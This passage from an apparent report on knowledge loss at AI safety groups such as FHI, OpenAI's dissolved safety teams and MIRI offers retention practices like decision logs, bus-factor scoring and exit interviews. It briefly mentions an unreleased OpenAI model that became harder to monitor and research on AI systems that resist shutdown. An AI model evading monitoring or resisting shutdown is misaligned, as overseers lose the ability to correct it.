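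However, Anthropic's agents had a clear score to improve. Much of FHI's work was deciding which neglected questions mattered, and no quick test could show whether it had chosen well. If AI models can produce hundreds of plausible results in a week, researchers who can tell which ones matter may become more valuable. Closing the group that trained such people would then be a greater loss than before.

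AI models also can't infer facts that nobody recorded, such as how many people left the AI question blank in FHI's 2008 survey or what would have persuaded Oxford's philosophy faculty to lift its hiring freeze. To learn why an unreleased OpenAI model became harder to monitor, they would need access to that model and its training records. Someone outside the company could only test general explanations on other models.

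Rediscovery helps most with technical documents and tools, because an AI model can derive a result again or write new code. It can replace some of an individual's technical knowledge if there is a reliable way to check the answer. It can't restore a particular partnership or a working group that others can visit, though a researcher with many AI agents may need fewer human partners.

The two arguments partly weaken each other. If AI models can restore lost knowledge within weeks, it matters little how quickly that knowledge becomes outdated. Rapid ageing makes a loss matter less mainly when nobody can restore the knowledge, but much of that knowledge, such as experienced judgement and the habits of a good group, ages slowly.

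### How the three main cases compare

The table below shows what had become of each case's knowledge by December 2026. "Kept" means the original organisation or the public can still use it, "dispersed" means it survives mainly at other organisations, and "locked inside a company" means it probably survives but outsiders can't use it. The last label also covers MIRI's unpublished research, although MIRI is a non-profit. Where parts of a case's knowledge had different fates, the label describes the larger or more important part, unless the table gives two labels.

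Several scores are close calls. For example, FHI's former colleagues can still talk to each other, but most of those who stayed until the end no longer work together every day. Some losses, mainly of documents and tools, matter less because the knowledge goes out of date or is easy to rediscover, but this would not change any score. Neither destruction nor redistribution describes what happened to much of OpenAI's work, which may be intact but is of no use to other researchers unless the company releases it.

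| Where the knowledge sits | FHI | OpenAI's dissolved safety teams | MIRI's technical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Dispersed: former members work at non-profits, universities, AI companies and government agencies | Dispersed: most of the leaders left, though other researchers took new roles at OpenAI | Dispersed: the agent foundations team left, while Soares and Yudkowsky stayed but mostly do other work |
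| Working relationships | Lost: most of the senior researchers now have different employers, although the governance team stayed together | Unknown: Leike and Kirchner still work together, but outsiders can't tell whether reassigned staff do | Unknown: Demski still builds on Eisenstat's ideas, but there is little public record of the others |
| Documents | Kept: the final report, papers and archived web pages are public, though private drafts may be gone | Locked inside a company: several papers are public, but internal plans and records of failed work are not | Kept for the published theory, locked for the 2017–2020 programme: MIRI has not released its notes |
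| Tools and data | Unknown: staff returned their computers, and no public account says whether anyone copied the files | Locked inside a company: OpenAI released some code and small networks, but not GPT-4 or its training system | Unknown: MIRI never released the code, and outsiders can't tell whether it still runs |
| The working group itself | Lost: nobody can visit FHI, and it is too early to say whether the Mimir Center will replace it | Lost: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment no longer exist as teams, though OpenAI says Preparedness does | Lost: the agent foundations team left MIRI without an agreed leader or agenda |

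## How a small research organisation can keep its knowledge

If a group waits until it is closing to record what it knows, it will already have lost much of that knowledge, as FHI had. The most useful practices therefore have to start during normal work, even though they seem least urgent then.

Nobody has tested these practices in AI safety groups. The most detailed advice comes from the nuclear industry, where a power plant can run for longer than most careers. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2017 guide, *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, collects methods from plants in several countries. It describes its guidance as expert opinion and implementation as "often a weak point". There is better evidence on what happens to groups that don't prepare. Most of it comes from open-source software, because anyone can look up who wrote which file and when they stopped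 contributing.

### How often a project depends on one person

A project's bus factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it for 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The estimate was the size of the smallest group of developers who were the main authors of at least half the files. In 57% of projects, that was one person. In 16% of projects, all of these core developers had at some point stopped contributing for at least a year. Of those projects, 41% recovered, usually because a single new person took over.

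In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular. Almost 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those had attracted a new core developer. Small research groups are probably more like these projects than like the famous ones.

A second core developer seems to help less than one might hope. Projects with a bus factor of one made up 57% of the sample that Avelino and colleagues studied and 66% of the projects that lost all their core developers. This implies they lost everybody only about one and a half times as often as the other projects, though the comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different points in the projects' lives. The difference should be much larger if people left independently, so colleagues presumably often leave for the same reason, such as a lack of money.

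The bus factor is also only an estimate, and it can overstate or understate the risk. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), developers of only 39% of the systems surveyed agreed that losing the people the method had identified would cause trouble. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects, about 84% of which have a single contributor, and shows that developers who use several names make a project look safer than it is. A group of eight doesn't need software to estimate its risk, because it can ask who could do each task alone.

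### Habits for normal work

The times in this table are rough estimates for a group of about eight people, since no study has measured them.

| Practice | What it keeps | Staff time | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Which options the group rejected, and why | 10 minutes per decision | People record the choice but not the alternatives |
| Research notebook | Settings and failed runs that a paper omits | 10 minutes a day each | Only its owner can understand it |
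| Shared code that a second person has run | Steps the author did not think to mention | Half a day per project | Nobody runs it again after the first check |
| Paired ownership of tasks | Skills and contacts, including some tacit knowledge | An hour or two a week per pair | The second person watches but never does the task |
| Failure write-ups | What went wrong and what to try next | Two hours a month | Nobody has time to write them, or nobody reads them |

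A decision log entry needs only a few lines on the choice, the rejected options, the reasons, and what would reopen the question. Demski's reasons for dropping the approach that ran into Löb's theorem would have fitted into one entry. Software developers call such notes architecture decision records. *Knowledge Lever Risk Management for Software Engineering* (2026) recommends them as protection against losing the reasons for a design when a lead architect leaves, but it offers a model without measurements from real teams. According to the IAEA, Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has similarly required its research institutes to list the possible solutions to each research problem, describe the one they chose, and give their criteria. There is no report of whether anyone later used these lists.

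Notebooks were useful in at least one case, Collins's sapphire study, where the Moscow team's notebooks revealed the poor-quality crystal.

The case for having a second person run the code also rests on examples. In *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), an AI engineer describes relying on a data-labelling tool whose developer had graduated and stopped maintaining it. Eventually, the only way to install it was with a list of software versions saved on the engineer's computer. If a colleague had tried to install it on a clean machine once a year, they might have found the problem while the developer was still around to fix it.

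Many software teams already ask a colleague to review each code change. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found that this reduces the risk from turnover with little extra effort, which is the best available evidence for paired ownership. However, the calculation assumes that anyone who has reviewed a file knows it, when a reviewer may still be unable to repair the program alone. Part of the measured benefit follows from that assumption.

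The evidence on failure write-ups is mostly discouraging. NASA has had an online database of lessons from its projects since 1994 and required managers to contribute to it. Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002) reports that only 23% of surveyed managers had ever done so. They were too busy, found the database hard to search, and were reluctant to discuss mistakes.

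Ten years later, NASA's Office of Inspector General surveyed the managers of 28 space projects for its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Sixteen had consulted the database and 12 had added to it. The database cost $782,000 in the 2011 financial year. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five, though some of Glenn's money paid for agency-wide work.

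Timing may have been part of the problem. From 2007, NASA let managers wait until the end of a project to record its lessons. Two years later, senior officials sent a letter urging them to hold workshops while memories were fresh, but the chief engineer saw no measurable improvement. A small group could instead discuss a failure at one regular meeting a month and write it up before the meeting ends, so that at least the people in the room hear about it.

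In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study of a national space research centre, six of ten participants described losing knowledge of past failures because developers kept joining and leaving. Others had no time to write, or could not find what their colleagues had written in several systems.

### When someone leaves

The IAEA suggests starting an exit interview by having the leaver list what they know, how important each item is, whether anyone has written it down, and who else knows it. The interviewer asks for the important details later. Suggested questions include what the person would tell a replacement if they had only one day left, what they had to learn the hard way, and which past errors could happen again. A research group might also ask which abandoned idea the person would still like to try.

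Two such conversations, with preparation and notes, would take perhaps a day and a half of staff time. The IAEA also has a quicker version, a form that leavers fill in alone. It covers up to five main tasks, as well as the meetings they attend, the approvals they give and their unfinished actions.

Interviews are good at collecting contacts, locations and reasons, but they miss details like the position of the laser's capacitor. There is also little evidence that interviews help the successor. The IAEA suggests counting interviews and reports, and its example of success is a plant that has carried out more than 80% of its plans, but such a plant could still have nobody who can do the job.

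A period of overlap is better for skills, as the sapphire and laser cases show, but it can take a long time. In 2004 the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee planned to replace an engineer who analysed pipes using software unique to the plant. His managers estimated that a graduate could become proficient in about six months but would need two years on the job to answer urgent questions quickly. Most people who resign give a few weeks' notice, and a small organisation often can't hire a successor before they go. A colleague can take over in the meantime, which is easier if they already share the task.

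Having a leaver and their successor overlap costs at least the successor's salary for as long as the overlap lasts. It also leaves nothing for the next successor to read unless one of them takes notes. Konecni, Carrillo de Fischer and Martinez describe the IAEA's own procedure for planned departures, in which the recipients of the knowledge are chosen early and the last step is to assess how well the method worked. A group can do a simple version of that assessment by asking the successor to do the task alone while the leaver is still there to help.

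A group could also offer to pay departing staff to answer questions for a few hours over the following year, if their new employers' confidentiality rules allow it. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) cites interviews with 27 practitioners and managers at three companies, which found that former developers could sometimes still pass on knowledge after they left.

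All of this is easier with an up-to-date record of who knows what. ČEZ, a Czech energy company, identified about 80 people with unique knowledge at each of its two nuclear plants and regularly updated the list. A team of eight could update its own list in an hour every three months. Such lists go out of date, and they can be wrong from the start because managers tend to assume their best performers are the hardest to replace.

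### An example with eight people

Suppose a safety group with eight members lists its ten most important tasks and asks who could do each one alone. Six tasks have a bus factor of one, meaning only one person can do them. The group scores these six by the IAEA's method, rating from 1 to 5 how soon the person is likely to leave and how hard they would be to replace, then multiplying the two ratings. Nuclear plants base the first rating mainly on retirement dates, while a young research group would have to go by contracts and honest conversations. When the group counts the hours needed to train a second person for a task, it includes both the trainer's and the trainee's time.

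| Task | Who can do it alone | Risk score | Hours to train a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the main tests of AI models | Ana, Ben | | |
| Repair the code for those tests | Ben | 4 × 4 = 16 | 60 |
| Judge whether a surprising result is real | Ana | 2 × 5 = 10 | 100 |
| Explain why the group dropped earlier approaches | Chloe | 5 × 5 = 25 | 30 |
| Arrange access to a company's unreleased models | Dev | 4 × 5 = 20 | 40 |
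| Write grant applications | Dev, Elif | | |
| Pay staff and keep the accounts | Elif, Farid | | |
| Maintain the labelled data | Grace | 3 × 3 = 9 | 40 |
| Supervise new researchers | Ana, Chloe | | |
| Run the website and online accounts | Hugo | 2 × 2 = 4 | 10 |

Eight people working 40 hours a week have 3,840 hours in a 12-week quarter, and 5% of that is 192 hours. Covering all six tasks would take 280 hours. The group starts with the highest-risk tasks, which are Chloe's, Dev's and Ben's, and spends 130 hours on them. The remaining 62 hours aren't enough to train somebody in Ana's judgement, so the group spends 50 of them covering Grace's and Hugo's tasks.

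That is a sensible plan for the first quarter, but the method is biased against tacit knowledge, which takes the longest to pass on. A group that always picks what fits the budget might never get to it. The group could use its last 12 hours to let Farid sit in when Ana checks odd results, and set aside 100 hours for this in the next quarter.

The choice of the second person matters too. Sharing a task between Ana and Chloe gives little protection if they would probably leave together to start their own institute. At the end of the quarter, each of the five owners should leave their task to the second person for a week. If the second person gets stuck, the task still has a bus factor of one.

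### AI assistants as organisational memory

AI assistants can make existing records much easier to use. Most search a group's files for relevant passages, then use a language model to write an answer from them. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems on about 500,000 documents from an imaginary company, including chats, emails and meeting transcripts. The systems answered 51% to 69% of 500 questions correctly, and simple keyword search did best.

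The systems correctly answered only 33% to 45% of questions that avoided the documents' own wording. Newcomers are likely to ask such questions because they don't know the group's jargon. When an answer depended on finding every relevant document, the systems got 35% to 40% right. A small group might do better, because the searches worked better on smaller collections and newer models than the GPT-5.4 used in the test are available. Most of the researchers work for Onyx, an AI software company, and had no obvious reason to make such systems look bad.

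All three systems recognised the 20 questions whose answers were not in the files, but a system that invented an answer one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

Employees seem to want such tools. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which 55 people at a company asked an assistant roughly 4,000 questions, an average of more than 70 each. These figures don't show whether the answers were right.

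An AI assistant may be able to put into words something an expert could not, though it can't recover what was never recorded. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 320 short exchanges in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow, and people with no experience of tutoring mathematics then used these steps to respond to other children's mistakes.

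On a ten-point scale, novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those who used a framework based on interviews with expert tutors scored 0.43 points below, and those who used the model's steps scored about the same as the experts. The model's steps mainly made the replies more caring, and did not make them clearly more useful than the interview-based framework did. An AI model did the scoring.

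Somebody still had to record hundreds of examples of experts at work. A safety group could collect its own examples by recording meetings where senior researchers discuss test results, as Demski recorded his research meetings. An assistant might do the editing for him.

AI models can also interview people. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent questioned the staff of simulated companies about a database and achieved a recall rate of 94.9%, often without reaching the person who had originally known the answer. Real colleagues are busier and more forgetful than simulated ones. *Expert Mind* (2026) proposes a similar system for retiring experts in the energy industry but only outlines how to evaluate it.

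### Preparing to close

A group may no longer control its money or its website by the time it announces its closure, so it has to make most of these arrangements earlier. The times are again estimates.

| Practice | What it keeps | Staff time | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reserve | People who can still explain the records | A few hours a year | A host institution controls the money |
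| Named custodian | Access to files, accounts and contacts | An hour a month, for years | The custodian lacks the passwords or loses interest |
| Deposit in a repository | Papers, data and code | Two or three days | The files survive but nobody can run them |
| Open licence | Other people's right to copy and adapt the work | A day, or more with many contributors | The group can't find everyone who owns the material |
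| Final report | Reasons, failures and unfinished ideas | Several weeks | The writer leaves out disputes and failed research |

The only support for keeping a reserve is advice. If an organisation has eight people who each cost $10,000 a month, keeping two of them for three months after the others leave would cost $60,000, which is less than one month's normal spending. A group inside a university should find out in advance whether it could spend that money, because FHI had a large unspent grant and still could not hire.

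The evidence for a custodian is better, though indirect. Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers who had rescued abandoned software. Of the 27 who described obstacles, five said they had trouble getting access to the main copy of the code, sometimes because the old maintainers had disappeared. More than half of the rescuers had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and about half of the rescued projects were revived entirely by previous contributors. A former collaborator who still needs the work may therefore make a better custodian than a volunteer with no stake in it. Acting quickly also helps, since almost two-thirds of the projects that found a new core developer did so within a year.

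Only one rescuer said the open licence helped. The others may have taken it for granted because all of these projects were already public. A research group can't take a licence for granted, because its staff, its host and outside contributors may each own part of its work.

Depositing files in a repository takes little work, and strangers can use them years later. Nourry and colleagues took their list of software projects from a January 2020 snapshot, which they found in the public repository Zenodo more than four years later. Moving a whole forum or wiki is a much larger job.

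Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) shows what a fairly orderly closure can leave behind. It opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, and some of its researchers worked on AI safety, including how to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. A commenter on *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called GPI the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

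The Global Priorities Institute's website is now its final record. It has a short history, summaries of selected papers, and a list of publications that marks which authors were on the staff, so a reader with a question can work out whom to ask. People can also sign up for news of any project that continues the institute's mission. The research agendas may be the most useful part, because they show which questions the institute considered important and had not yet answered.

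GPI's website gives no reason for the closure, so outsiders can't tell whether GPI had the same administrative troubles as FHI. The site doesn't list abandoned projects either. GPI issued dozens of its publications itself as working papers or technical reports, and any that no journal has published need a copy elsewhere in case the site disappears.

Arbital left a frank history of its failure but a website that barely worked. FHI left both an archive and a final report, but it had a staff member who was willing to write the report.
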